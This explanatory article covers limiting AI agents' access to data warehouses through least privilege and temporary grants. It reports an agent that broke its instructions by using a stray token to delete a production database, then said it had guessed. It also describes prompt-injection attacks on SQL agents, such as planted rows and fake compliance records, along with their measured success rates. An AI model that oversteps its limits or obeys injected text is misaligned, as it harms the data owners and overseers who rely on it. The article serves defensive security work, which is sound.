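# Least-privilege and zero-standing-privilege access for AI agents that query data warehouses

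## How an AI agent gets access to a data warehouse

A data warehouse is a database that gathers an organisation's records (sales, stock, customers, payroll) in one place for analysis. Examples include Snowflake, BigQuery and Databricks SQL. Analysts query a warehouse in SQL, the standard database query language, or look at dashboards that programmers have built on it. Companies now also let AI agents run queries. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps. When someone types a question in plain English, the model writes SQL, reads the result and composes an answer.

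An AI agent needs permission to read the data in a warehouse. Somebody has to decide whose permission it uses, how many tables that permission covers and how long it lasts. Least privilege and zero standing privilege are two rules for making those decisions. Least privilege limits a program to the permissions its task needs, and zero standing privilege removes those permissions once the task is over.

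### From the chat window to the table and back

Suppose Ana is an analyst at a retailer with 400 tables in its data warehouse. She asks the company's chat assistant which product categories drove last month's rise in returns at the northern stores. The answer requires four tables, which hold returns, order lines, products and stores.

The chat assistant is the host application. It sends Ana's question to the model together with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and an input format. The model has no connection to the warehouse and can only produce text. When the next step requires data, the model writes a tool call containing the name of the SQL tool and a query as the argument, and ordinary software carries out the call.

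Many companies connect hosts to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. According to MCP's *Architecture* (2026), the host runs a separate client for each server, and the servers provide the tools. The host keeps the full conversation, and a server receives only what it needs for the call. The database therefore tends to receive a query without the question that prompted it, which makes it hard to judge there whether the query suits the task.

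Snowflake runs its own MCP server and documents how clients use it. The client sends a `tools/list` request to learn which tools exist and a `tools/call` request to use one. Each request carries a credential that proves an identity to the database. For a person, this is usually a token obtained by signing in; for a script or service, it can be an access token created beforehand. The client puts the token in the request header, so the token doesn't have to enter the model's context. Snowflake matches the token to one of its users and runs the query with that user's role. If the role lacks permission for a table in the query, the query fails. Otherwise, the server returns the rows, cutting off the response at 250 KB.

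The warehouse then sends the data to the client, which passes it to the company that runs the model, under that company's terms. The model reads the rows as additional text and writes either Ana's answer or another query. Database permissions control which data leaves the warehouse, but not what happens to it afterwards.

The sequence is much the same for a retailer that builds its own tool, though the components differ. In either case, the query runs in a database session, a connection during which the database attributes every statement to one identity with certain roles active. MCP used to have sessions too, which linked a client's successive requests. The Model Context Protocol (2026) removed them in its 28 July revision, so each request is now independent, though Snowflake's server still follows the November 2025 revision. This change doesn't affect what an agent may read, because the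 database session determines that.

### Principals, privileges and roles

The *principal* is the identity whose permissions the database checks. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called it "the unit of accountability". Ana is a principal, and so is a *service account*, an identity that belongs to software rather than a person. The retailer has to choose which of the two its agent will use. The model is not a principal, because the permission check depends on the user the credential belongs to and that user's roles, regardless of who or what wrote the query.

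A *privilege* is permission for one kind of operation on one object. In Snowflake, reading a table requires the SELECT privilege on the table and the USAGE privilege on the database and schema (a grouping of tables) that contain it. Running the query also requires USAGE on a compute cluster. Administrators usually grant privileges to a *role*, a named set of privileges, and then grant the role to users. According to Snowflake's *Overview of Access Control*, the database denies any access that a grant does not allow, and no super-user can bypass this check.

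Roles can also contain other roles. Suppose administrators grant the role `returns_reader` to the role `merchandising`, and grant `merchandising` to Ana. She can now read everything that either role covers. This inheritance saves a lot of work, but it also means that nobody may ever have written down the full list of tables Ana can read. If an administrator adds a table to `returns_reader`, every role that contains it gains the table too. Snowflake also offers *future grants*, which give a role a privilege on every table that anyone later creates in a schema. A service account with a future grant gains access to new tables without anyone deciding that an agent should read them.

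A role takes effect only when a session activates it. A Snowflake session has exactly one primary role and any number of secondary roles, and the user can read whatever any of them allows. An agent's session often starts in the user's default role because some MCP clients, including Claude, cannot request a specific role. For MCP connections, Snowflake recommends leaving secondary roles off and allowing only a narrow, dedicated role. According to Snowflake's *Access control and authentication*, an agent that a customer builds inside Snowflake uses the roles active in the caller's session, and permission to call the agent does not include permission to read the tables it queries.

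### Queries that nobody wrote in advance

AI agents connect to databases in the same way as dashboards and stock systems. The difference is that programmers write an ordinary application's SQL queries before anyone uses it, and the user supplies only values such as a date or a store number. Anyone with the code can therefore list the tables the application uses. If a dashboard uses 12 tables, its account needs access to only those 12, which an administrator can grant once.

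An AI agent has no fixed code that someone could read to determine its permissions in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) contrasts agents with phone apps, whose developers can settle the permissions before installation because an app does a fixed set of things. An agent starts from a request in natural language and composes its program as it goes, so the right permissions are known only once somebody states the task, and they change when the task does. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue in a software project, which requires write access to a comment box, and then to summarize the same issue, which requires only read access.

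Agents also issue many queries just to find out what a database contains. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model 22 tasks that each required data from two databases. They ran every task twice and labelled what the model did at each step. It issued an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt. About seven of these explored tables and columns, 4.28 tried part of the query, and only 1.26 tried to answer the whole question. Roughly half the attempts ended in a correct answer. Adding background hints, such as which column held the relevant information, lowered the average to 10.38 queries per attempt.

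The exact counts deserve little weight because 22 tasks is a small sample and newer models have overtaken o3. The pattern seems more likely to hold with newer models, because any agent that is new to a database has to explore it before it can answer, unless somebody tells it where to look.

This complicates access control because Ana's question needs only four tables, but the agent may open a dozen to find them. The easy fix is to let the agent's account read everything, but then the agent can read payroll data while answering a question about returned shoes.

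### Least privilege and zero standing privilege

Half a century ago, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information. One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. They compared it to the military "need-to-know" rule, and they presented all eight principles as warnings of possible trouble in a design, not as absolute rules.

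The definition of least privilege covers programs as well as people, so it applies directly to an AI agent. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design based on this principle. A long-lived agent holds the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, it hands over to a new agent that receives only the data the task needs. The system discards the new agent when the task ends.

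In everyday administration, least privilege tends to limit how much access a principal has, but not how long the access lasts. A role that grants exactly the access a job needs still grants it overnight, when nobody is doing the job. Security engineers call this a *standing privilege*, one that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it.

The research firm Gartner coined the term *zero standing privilege*, according to *Zero Standing Privilege (ZSP)*, a glossary entry by the security vendor Delinea. A Gartner report of 6 September 2019 by Felix Gaehtgens, Abhyuday Data and Michael Kelley contains an early statement of the idea. It dealt with privileged accounts, such as those of system administrators. Companies were already locking the passwords of these accounts in a digital vault and changing them often, but anyone who got into an account still gained its powers. The analysts recommended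 *just-in-time access*, which a user requests when needed and holds for a limited time. They called zero standing privilege "the purest form of JIT", as quoted in a press release by Remediant (2019), a company that sells such software.

*Gartner: standing privileges in IT are a risk* (Virkkula, 2019), a post for another vendor, repeated the report's forecast that 40% of privileged access activity would work this way by 2022, up from 10%. Both companies had an obvious interest in that number, but the argument about vaults does not depend on it. The same argument applies to the warehouse, because even if the retailer changed its agent's password every hour, the current password would still open all 400 tables.

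The three settings of a temporary grant are time, entitlements and approvals, which the security company CyberArk abbreviates to TEA. CyberArk's *What is TEA?* defines time as how long the access lasts, entitlements as the permissions it contains, and approvals as the checks a request must pass first, which a person or an automated rule can carry out. In *Zero Standing Privileges*, also written for CyberArk, Kirkwood (2024) argues that these controls are what zero standing privilege adds to just-in-time access. What counts as zero standing privilege is disputed, and an article from the Cloud Security Alliance objects that most vendors only activate roles that already exist.

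### The retailer in numbers

The retailer is an invented example, and its figures are there so that different ways of limiting the agent can go side by side.

| Set of tables | Number |
|---|---|
| In the warehouse | 400 |
| Readable by the agent's service account | 400 |
| Approved by administrators for AI use | 150 |
| Readable by Ana | 60 |
| Approved for AI use and readable by Ana | 35 |
| Needed for Ana's question | 4 |

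Ana has permission to read 35 of the tables that administrators have approved for AI, including the four her question needs. She may also read 25 tables that they have not approved, and they have approved 115 that she may not read.

The agent runs 50 tasks a week, and each takes 15 minutes. That adds up to 12.5 hours, or about 7% of the week, but the service account's privileges are in force for all 168 hours.

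The retailer can limit how long the agent has access separately from what it can access. It could give the agent access for 15 minutes per task and still expose 400 tables, or it could limit the agent to four tables and leave them open all year. Approvals are harder to tighten, because a person who had to approve every task would get ten requests each working day, most of them dull, and would probably soon stop reading them. An automated rule will therefore have to approve most requests, and somebody has to write that rule before Ana asks anything.

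## Prompt injection and the queries it can run

A language model receives its instructions, the user's question and the rows from the warehouse as one sequence of text. An attacker can exploit this through *prompt injection*, which means placing an instruction in text that the model should treat as data, so that the model follows it. A chatbot that can only produce text may then give an embarrassing reply, but an agent that writes SQL may submit a query for the attacker, and the warehouse will run it if the session's role has permission.

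### Typed instructions and planted rows

An attacker who can use the chat can type the instruction directly. At the retailer, an employee might ask the assistant to list everyone's salary. The model writes a query on the payroll table. The agent's service account can read that table, so the salaries appear in the chat, even though the employee's own account can't read the table.

An attacker can also store the instruction in the database for an agent to read later. Suppose the retailer's website asks customers why they are returning an item and saves their replies in the returns table. One customer writes an instruction meant for an AI agent. Weeks later, Ana asks what drove last month's returns, and the agent reads the replies to answer her. The customer's instruction enters the model's context along with several hundred complaints about sizing. If the model follows it, the next query does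 what the customer wanted, in a session that Ana started, and she may not notice. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent that is supposed to summarize products reads a malicious description and deletes the table.

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) tested both routes. They built a small job-listing site with a chatbot and two database tables, one for users and one for job posts. The chatbot used LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to other software, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the queries. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of statement. The researchers tried seven attacks, 30 times each. Where possible, they tested both a version of the chatbot that ran a single query per question and an agent version that could run several.

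With LangChain's standard prompt, the attacker could delete a table, change a record or copy out a whole table every time, just by asking. The researchers then added rules to the prompt. One rule allowed only queries that read data. With this rule, the model refused a blunt request to delete a table, but in every run it obeyed a longer message containing a made-up record showing that it had already complied. Another rule limited each user to their own records, but a user who claimed to be somebody else got that person's data in every run.

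For the indirect attacks, the researchers planted text in a job description. One text, meant to make the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs, worked every time on the single-query version and 60% of the time on the agent. The other text told the agent to change a victim's email address, which can be enough to take over an account through a password reset. The agent then ran an ordinary query and answered the original question as usual. This attack needs two queries, so it could work only on the agent, where it succeeded in every run.

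GPT-3.5 was easy to attack, and the six other models in the study had the same weakness wherever they worked well enough to run the chatbot. GPT-4 was the most resistant, and the email attack failed on it in 2023. The later conference version, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), reports that this attack worked on GPT-4 too. For that version, the group also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, spending at most three hours on each. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable cases, counting each attack once per application and model. A small model the researchers trained to write malicious prompts succeeded in 11 of the 23, so some of this work can already be automated.

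### Why parameterised queries do not help

Ordinary SQL injection has affected websites for nearly 30 years, and programmers know how to stop it. It happens when a program builds a query by pasting in whatever the user typed. If the user types a quotation mark followed by some SQL, the mark ends the value and the database runs the rest as part of the command.

*Escaping* prevents this by marking special characters so that the database reads them as part of the value. A *parameterised query* is more reliable. The program sends a command with a placeholder, such as `SELECT price FROM products WHERE name = ?`, and supplies the value separately. The command's structure is already fixed, so the value cannot change it.

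Both methods assume that a programmer wrote the command beforehand, but with an agent, the model writes all of it. An injected query is valid SQL from the component meant to write SQL. It contains no stray quotation mark and no input value that has become part of the command. Pedro and colleagues rejected the usual sanitisation tools for this reason.

Parameterised queries don't help with planted rows either. The retailer's website may well have used one to save the customer's reply, and the database would have correctly stored it as text. The injection happens weeks later, when the model reads the reply.

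David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained the underlying problem in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can label the data, train models to give instructions priority, or scan for known attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but none separates instructions from data as a parameterised query does. He thinks there may never be a complete fix, and advises developers to limit what a successful attack can do.

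The retailer could restore the boundary by limiting its agent to queries that programmers wrote in advance, with blanks for dates and store numbers. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* objects that developers would have to predict all the data that future tasks might need, and proposes controlling which data can flow into a prompt instead. The objection seems right for a warehouse, because an agent with a fixed menu of queries would do little more than the dashboards the retailer already has.

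### Attacks on current data agents

The early experiments used models that are now several generations old. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent systems in *Data Agents Under Attack*. They tested four open-source systems (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and, in May 2026, two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and BigQuery's conversational agent. The attackers in the study could type prompts or plant data, but could not alter the model, the software or the database system.

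The researchers devised 14 attack techniques and wrote 25 versions of each, using the table and column names of real test databases. The techniques had three goals:

- **Hijack:** the agent does something unauthorised, such as running planted SQL or revealing protected records. Any unauthorised effect counts as a success.
- **Mislead:** the agent reports a false figure. The attack succeeds if the figure lands within 10% of the attacker's target.
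- **Drain:** the agent wastes resources. The attack succeeds if the request takes at least five times the model usage or running time of a comparable honest one.

Including reruns with other models, this came to 3,075 tests. Averaging the published results over the techniques for each goal gives these success rates:

| Goal | Databricks | BigQuery | Open-source systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack | 1% | 14% | 23–41% |
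| Mislead | 57% | 60% | 4–71% |
| Drain | 55% | 9% | 5–41% |

BigQuery's agent supports only SQL, so it faced 11 of the 14 techniques. DataInterpreter had the lowest figures among the open-source agents for misleading and draining because it often failed to connect to the database and so was not exposed to the attack.

Hijacking succeeded against Databricks in only one of 150 attempts. In many of the failed attempts, the agent cited the policy it had to follow, which suggests that the model's own refusals stopped many of them. When the researchers planted a false document that contradicted the tables or an existing policy, both commercial services followed it in 80% to 88% of tests. Narrower permissions might not help here, because the user may be entitled to read the false document.

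Wang and colleagues also ran DB-GPT with four different models. Across all 14 techniques, the attacks succeeded 36% of the time with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 17% to 18% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. But the attack closest to Ana's case, in which planted SQL ends up in the agent's next query, succeeded more often with Sonnet 4.6 (44%) and GPT-5.2 (48%) than with DeepSeek (24%). The gap between 24% and 48% is only six successes against twelve, so it may be chance, but the result still gives little reason to rely on a better model for protection.

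Resistance has improved since then. In November 2026, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* reported tests of five models against prompt injection through documents. The attacks succeeded on average 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. For attacks that tried to extract data, the success rate against Sonnet 5 was 2%.

A planted row gets many attempts, so even a 2% success rate per attempt can make a successful attack likely. Suppose all 50 of the retailer's weekly tasks read the customer's reply, and each reading has an independent 2% chance of setting off the attack. The chance of at least one success in a week is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. This figure overstates the danger of one planted reply, because many tasks never touch the returns table and a text that fails once will often fail again. But a customer can return more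 than one item and try a different text each time.

### The session's privileges limit the damage

If some injections will succeed, the retailer needs to know how much they can reach. Security engineers call this the *blast radius*, meaning everything that someone can read, change or delete once an agent or its credential is compromised. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) derives it from what the agent can do, including through its credentials, its network connections and any services that act for it. A warning in the prompt does not remove any of these. David C's similar test for developers is to imagine handing the agent's tools directly to the attacker.

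*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, August 2026), a review of old web vulnerabilities in new AI applications, describes a database case that does badly on this test. A website visitor has no database account, but the site's chatbot has one that can reach every table and run any SQL statement, so anyone who can steer the chatbot has, in effect, the same access. The case comes from the job-listing experiment of 2023, so it is not independent evidence. The paper's own tests, on seven models, concerned a different attack, in which an agent sends web requests from inside a company's server. The paper is useful here because it explains that the model usually gives the attacker a path to an existing weakness rather than creating a new one. In this case, the weakness is an account with far too many privileges.

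Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, examined 254 public MCP servers that connect agents to SQL databases. They compared the privileges in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code, sorting both into the classes of reading, writing and administration. In 81.5% of cases, the instructions specified a higher class than the code used. The instructions for 47 servers specified full administrative access, but 31 of those servers only read or inserted rows. One server's instructions recommended a superuser account to read three tables of metadata.

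These are setup instructions from public code repositories, and a careful company may ignore them. The comparison also leaves out queries that are configured only when the server runs, so some servers may need more access than their code shows. Even so, following the instructions will often give an agent permissions it never needs.

Ma and colleagues then demonstrated the result by giving an analytics server, meant only to read data, a credential with administrative privileges. Its usual report ran normally. Hostile text then led the agent to choose an administrative operation, and the database deleted a table of names and email addresses. The audit log recorded a valid operation by an authenticated account. When the researchers repeated the attack with a separate control that limited the server to reading, the report still ran but the deletion failed.

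The retailer can work out its own exposure before any attack takes place. Suppose that the customer's reply takes over the agent while it is answering Ana's question. The injected queries can read the following tables:

| Privileges in the session | Tables within reach | Tables beyond Ana's question |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's service account | 400 | 396 |
| Ana's own privileges | 60 | 56 |
| Ana's privileges, limited to tables approved for AI | 35 | 31 |
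| A role for this question only | 4 | 0 |

The model, the planted text and its chance of success are the same in every row. Moving from the service account to Ana's privileges removes access to 340 tables, and a role limited to the single question removes another 56. Table counts are a crude measure, since one payroll table may matter more than 50 tables of store opening hours. The number of accessible tables also doesn't fall to zero, because the agent has to read the returns table to do its job, and that table contains the planted text.

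How much an attacker gains also depends on what they could already query. If Ana types a hostile instruction, a session with her own privileges gives her nothing new, because she could already query those 60 tables. The service account would give her 340 more. A customer starts with no access to the warehouse, so even the four tables are a gain if the data can get back to them.

David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This works for an assistant that reads email from strangers and doesn't need powerful tools while doing so. Applied literally to the warehouse, the rule would leave the agent with a customer's privileges as soon as it read a customer's reply. Customers can't access any tables, so Ana would get no answer.

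Database privileges also limit only what happens in the database, and many data agents can run Python code as well as SQL. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, three of the four open-source systems had some hijacks that reached the host computer, the network or files outside the agent's workspace. This happened in 9.3% of attempts on the worst system. DB-GPT ran its code in an isolated container, and no attack got out of the container.

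### What read-only access still allows

Ana's question requires only the SELECT privilege, so the retailer can remove the agent's ability to change rows or delete tables without making it less useful to her. This protects against attacks that try to change or delete data. One of the five applications in the 2025 study had code that blocked writes to the database, and the hired analysts never got past the block.

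Pedro and colleagues tested how well a read-only database role works on its own. They added a chatbot to an existing online bookshop, loaded about two million book reviews and repeated their seven attacks. The role stopped the four attacks that needed to change data: deleting a table, editing a record, getting around the prompt's ban on writing, and replacing the victim's email address. It did not stop the attacker from copying out a table, reading another user's records or planting a false answer. These three attacks need only SELECT permission, which the chatbot must have to answer anything.

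An attacker who is using the chat can read the leaked data in the answer, but one who planted a row in the database needs another way to get the data out. The security firm General Analysis demonstrated one such method in 2025, using a database on the hosting platform Supabase. Willison (2025) describes the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains hidden instructions. The assistant's database role bypasses the rules that restrict which rows each user can see, so the assistant can read a private table of access tokens. It then writes the tokens into the support ticket, where the attacker can read them.

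Willison points out that the attack combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Here the data left through a write to the database, which read-only access would have blocked. Supabase recommends read-only mode as the default for its MCP server. In that mode, the server runs SQL as a database user that cannot write.

But an agent often has other ways to send data out. Suppose the retailer lets its agent email reports to store managers. The customer's planted text could then make the agent read the payroll table, which read-only access allows, and email the contents to an outside address. Even without an email tool, the agent could add salaries to Ana's answer, which she isn't meant to see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) still ranks prompt injection as the main concern in read-only mode. Supabase had tried wrapping query results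 in warnings to the model and found that this reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Its main advice is to keep agents away from production data, but that is of little use to a retailer that needs its agent to answer questions about last month's returns.

In that September 2025 post, Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through its MCP server. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), in *Words Become SQL*, found few public reports of attackers destroying a company's database in this way, though they cite three officially catalogued vulnerabilities in the software that connects models to databases. They suspect that reports are scarce because companies disclose little and the systems are too new. Either explanation could be true, and the experiments are much better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often they do it.

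A user can sometimes learn protected data by combining permitted queries. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then the total in all regions except one. If the excluded region has a single taxpayer, subtracting one total from the other reveals that person's tax. At the retailer, the same subtraction would reveal the salary of the only employee at a small store. Attacks that combined several permitted queries like this succeeded in 8% to 44% of attempts on the open-source systems, 12% on BigQuery and none on Databricks.

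Read-only queries can also use up computing power. A join combines rows from two tables, and without a matching condition, it pairs every row in one with every row in the other. One attack led LAMBDA to run such a join on two tables of 13.8 million rows each, which makes about 190 trillion pairs. The system had no way to cancel the query and stopped responding for 30 minutes.

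## Stolen credentials, agent mistakes and the cost of standing access

Prompt injection works only while an agent is running, and the model may not follow the injected instructions. But someone who steals the agent's credential can connect to the warehouse directly and run any query the credential's privileges allow. An agent can also do damage without any attacker if its credential permits more than the task requires.

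### How a credential leaks

An agent's software must present a credential each time it connects, often with nobody there to type a password, so developers tend to keep the credential in a configuration file. They copy such files between laptops, and some copies end up in shared code repositories and backups. *Infostealers*, malicious programs that search infected computers for saved passwords and keys, can collect these credentials for criminals to sell.

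Logs can also leak the token. A debugging log that records full requests includes the token in each request's header, and the employees who can read the log may not be allowed to read the payroll table. The token can also enter the model's context by accident, for example when the agent opens a configuration file or a failed connection returns an error message containing the password. The token then goes to the company that runs the model, and an injected instruction can make the agent repeat it.

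Some credentials leak through third-party software. A Python package can usually read anything the program that loads it can, including the credential. A connector, which links an agent to another company's service, may store credentials for all its customers, so one break-in can expose hundreds of companies.

The warehouse checks whether a credential is valid but usually can't tell who is using it, so a thief who connects with an agent's credential at any hour gets the same rows as the agent. A standing credential keeps working until somebody revokes it, which requires knowing that it exists. *Every agent is a database user* (Lamberts, 2026), a column published by Lamberts's IT company, cites figures the Cloud Security Alliance collected in May, which show that half of organisations cannot say who owns their AI or agent identities and 78% have no documented process for creating or retiring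 them.

### Old passwords and the Snowflake thefts of 2024

By 14 April 2024, an attacker had begun logging in to companies' Snowflake accounts, copying their data and demanding money. Mandiant, Google's security company, investigated. Up to 165 organisations may have lost data, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies ‘potentially exposed’ in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says*. They included Ticketmaster, the bank Santander and the car-parts retailer Advance Auto Parts. The Cloud Security Alliance puts the proceeds of the extortion at more than $2 million.

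The attacker used Snowflake customers' ordinary logins, which infostealers had taken from computers outside Snowflake. Mandiant found no evidence that the attacker had broken into Snowflake's own systems, SecurityWeek reported. TechTarget quotes Mandiant's finding that at least 79.7% of the accounts used had a credential that had leaked before the campaign. The oldest infection that Mandiant tied to one of these credentials dated from November 2020, according to CyberMaterial (2024), and the stolen password still worked nearly three and a half years later.

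According to SiliconANGLE (2024), the affected customers had not changed their credentials, required a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, or restricted logins to approved network locations. Any one of these precautions would probably have stopped most of the logins. None of them requires temporary roles, so the thefts are better evidence against old, unprotected passwords than for zero standing privilege.

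The thefts did not involve AI agents, but an agent's service account has the same weakness. Phone confirmation of logins can't protect it, because the account has no phone and nobody is available at night to respond. The retailer can still restrict the locations its agent connects from and replace the credential often.

### Tokens held by another company

Replacing a credential is harder when another company holds a copy. Salesloft, a sales software company, owns an AI chat agent called Drift. Drift's customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection used OAuth, a standard that lets an application access an account without the user's password. The application receives an *access token*, which usually expires soon, and often a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for new access tokens.

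Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole customers' tokens, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August the thieves used the tokens to run queries counting each customer's accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then exported records in bulk and searched them for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens. They deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived.

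Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use of stolen tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have lost data.

The stolen tokens included refresh tokens, so expiring each access token within the hour would have helped little. An agent's access lasts as long as the longest-lived credential that can produce new ones. The search for Snowflake tokens also shows how a theft from one system can lead to a theft from another. If an employee of the retailer had pasted a warehouse token into a support case, a thief could have reached the warehouse without attacking it.

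Narrow permissions did limit one part of the theft. The thieves also had tokens for Drift's email connection, which they used to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues note that these tokens gave access only to accounts that users had connected to Drift, not to others at the same company.

### A temporary credential can leak too

An attacker can steal a temporary credential while it is still valid. In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust published research on how this could happen in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of tools for building agents on AWS. AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs an agent's code in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from other systems. A customer can attach a role to the sandbox, which gives the code temporary AWS credentials.

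The flaw was in a function that installs Python packages in the sandbox. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) explains that the function pasted the package's name into a command and sent it to the sandbox to run. The function rejected names containing any of five characters that could start a second command, but it did not check for line breaks. Sergio Garcia, the BeyondTrust researcher, found that if a package name was followed by a line break and another command, the sandbox would run the added command too. That command could read the role's credentials.

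Amazon released a stricter check in April, but Garcia got past it too. Package names can include optional extras in square brackets, and the new check allowed almost anything between the brackets, including a command. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), a security bulletin of 23 July, recommends the version that fixed this second flaw. It puts quotation marks around each name so that the sandbox treats the name as text, much as escaping does in SQL.

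BeyondTrust's work was a demonstration with no victims. According to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), a real attack would have needed an unpatched version, a role attached to the sandbox and a way for the attacker to influence the package name. Text that the agent reads could provide that influence. For example, if the retailer's agent installed a package to draw Ana a chart, a customer's planted reply could suggest the package name.

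The sandbox's isolation held, but the credentials inside it gave access to whichever outside services the role's permissions allowed. A short credential lifetime would have given little protection, because the attacker's code ran in the same sandbox and could read the credentials immediately. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role if the code doesn't need AWS, and a role with narrow permissions if it does.

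### Nine seconds without an attacker

In April 2026, a start-up's coding agent hit a credential mismatch while working in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It tried to fix the problem itself, using an access token it found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume. The volume turned out to hold the company's production database and its backups. The founder wrote that the deletion took nine seconds.

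Lamberts recounts the case in his column. Somebody had created the token to manage web domains, but the hosting provider offered no way to limit it to that, so it could also delete volumes. The agent's instructions ruled out destructive actions without permission, but it wrote afterwards that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. The provider's chief executive said that if a user or an agent logs in and calls delete, "we will honour that request". After he stepped in, the start-up had its data back within the hour. The provider's newer delete commands have a built-in delay, and within days the provider patched the older command the agent had used.

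A token limited to managing domains could not have been used to delete the volume, however old it was. An expiry date might have prevented the deletion, but only if the token had happened to expire before the agent found it. A token issued that morning with the same permissions would have allowed the same damage in the same nine seconds.

Other AI systems have also used credentials that nobody meant them to have. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. At the retailer, an agent looking for a cost column might open the payroll table by mistake and send the salaries to the company that runs the model.

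### Counting exposure in table-hours

The retailer can put a rough number on how much access its agent holds. For each privilege, multiply a weight for how sensitive the data is by the number of hours the privilege is in force, and add up the results:

exposure = Σ (sensitivity weight × hours in force)

If every table has a weight of 1, the unit is a *table-hour*, meaning one table open to the agent for one hour. The service account can read 400 tables for all 168 hours of the week, or 400 × 168 = 67,200 table-hours. If each of the 50 weekly tasks instead got access to four tables for the 15 minutes it runs, the total would be 50 × 4 × 0.25 = 50 table-hours, or 1,344 times less.

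Most of that reduction comes from limiting which tables the agent can access. Going from 400 tables to four divides the exposure by 100, while going from 168 hours to the 12.5 hours when the agent is working divides it by about 13.

The total of 50 table-hours is correct only if access ends when the task does. If each credential lasts a full hour, the total rises to 50 × 4 × 1 = 200 table-hours, 150 of them after the agent has finished. The service account's total is still 336 times as large.

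Tables that matter more can be given larger weights. If the payroll table has a weight of 100 and the other 399 tables keep a weight of 1, the service account's exposure rises to 499 × 168 = 83,832, and payroll makes up a fifth of it. The total for the 50 tasks stays at 50 if none of them needs payroll. The weights are a matter of judgement, and two administrators could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

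These numbers measure access, not expected loss. To estimate the loss, the retailer would also need to know how likely a theft, an injection or a mistake is, how much data would get out before anyone noticed, and what that would cost. Cutting exposure by a factor of 1,344 doesn't make the retailer 1,344 times safer, partly because a thief may need only one table for one minute. The formula also gives every hour equal weight, although an injection can happen only while the agent is working and a thief can use a standing credential at any time.

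### Lifetime limits theft, and scope limits what happens during a task

Two arrangements with similar exposure can protect against different things. The retailer could give its agent a permanent account that reads only the 35 tables that are approved for AI and that Ana may read. Or it could give the agent access to all 400 tables, but only while a task is running.

| Agent's access | Table-hours a week | Tables an injection can reach during a task | Tables a stolen credential opens a day later |
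|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tables, all week | 67,200 | 400 | 400 |
| 35 tables, all week | 5,880 | 35 | 35 |
| 400 tables, during tasks only | 5,000 | 400 | 0 |
| 4 tables, during tasks only | 50 | 4 | 0 |

Switching off access between tasks scores slightly better on the exposure formula than the permanent 35-table account. It protects much better than that account does against a password that turns up in an old log. But it gives no protection against a customer's planted reply or an agent's mistake, because the agent reads the reply or opens the wrong table during a task, when all 400 tables are open.

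A short lifetime mainly limits the damage from theft, and only when some time passes between the theft and the use. Narrow scope limits the damage from injections and mistakes while the agent is working, and also from theft, since a stolen credential for four tables gives access to only those four. If the retailer could adopt only one, narrow scope would protect it against more kinds of trouble. But a permanent account is hard to keep narrow because it needs access to every table that any of its tasks might use, while access that ends with each task can be much narrower.

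### How far a one-hour lifetime helps against automated attackers

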